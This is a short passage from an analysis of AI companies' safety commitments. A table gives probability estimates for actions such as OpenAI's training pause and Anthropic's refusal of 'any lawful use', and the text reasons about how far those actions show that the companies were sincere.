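| OpenAI reportedly fell far short of 20% for its safety team | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| OpenAI made its safeguards depend partly on rivals | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Anthropic refused "any lawful use" | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" with its own limits | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| OpenAI paused its most capable training for 11 days | 90% | 60% | 60% |

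The estimate of Anthropic's sincerity after its refusal depends most on how much the company expected to gain by refusing. An observer who thinks 40% of insincere companies would have refused in order to impress customers and recruits should lower the estimate from 75% to 60%, the same as for OpenAI's pause.

Later events shouldn't change that estimate much. Refusing will have harmed Anthropic less than it seemed in March if the full appeals court removes the supply chain label, and more if the label stands for years. To judge what Anthropic intended, an observer should use the harm Amodei could foresee on 26 February, when he knew about the threats but not whether Hegseth would carry them out or whether a court would stop him.
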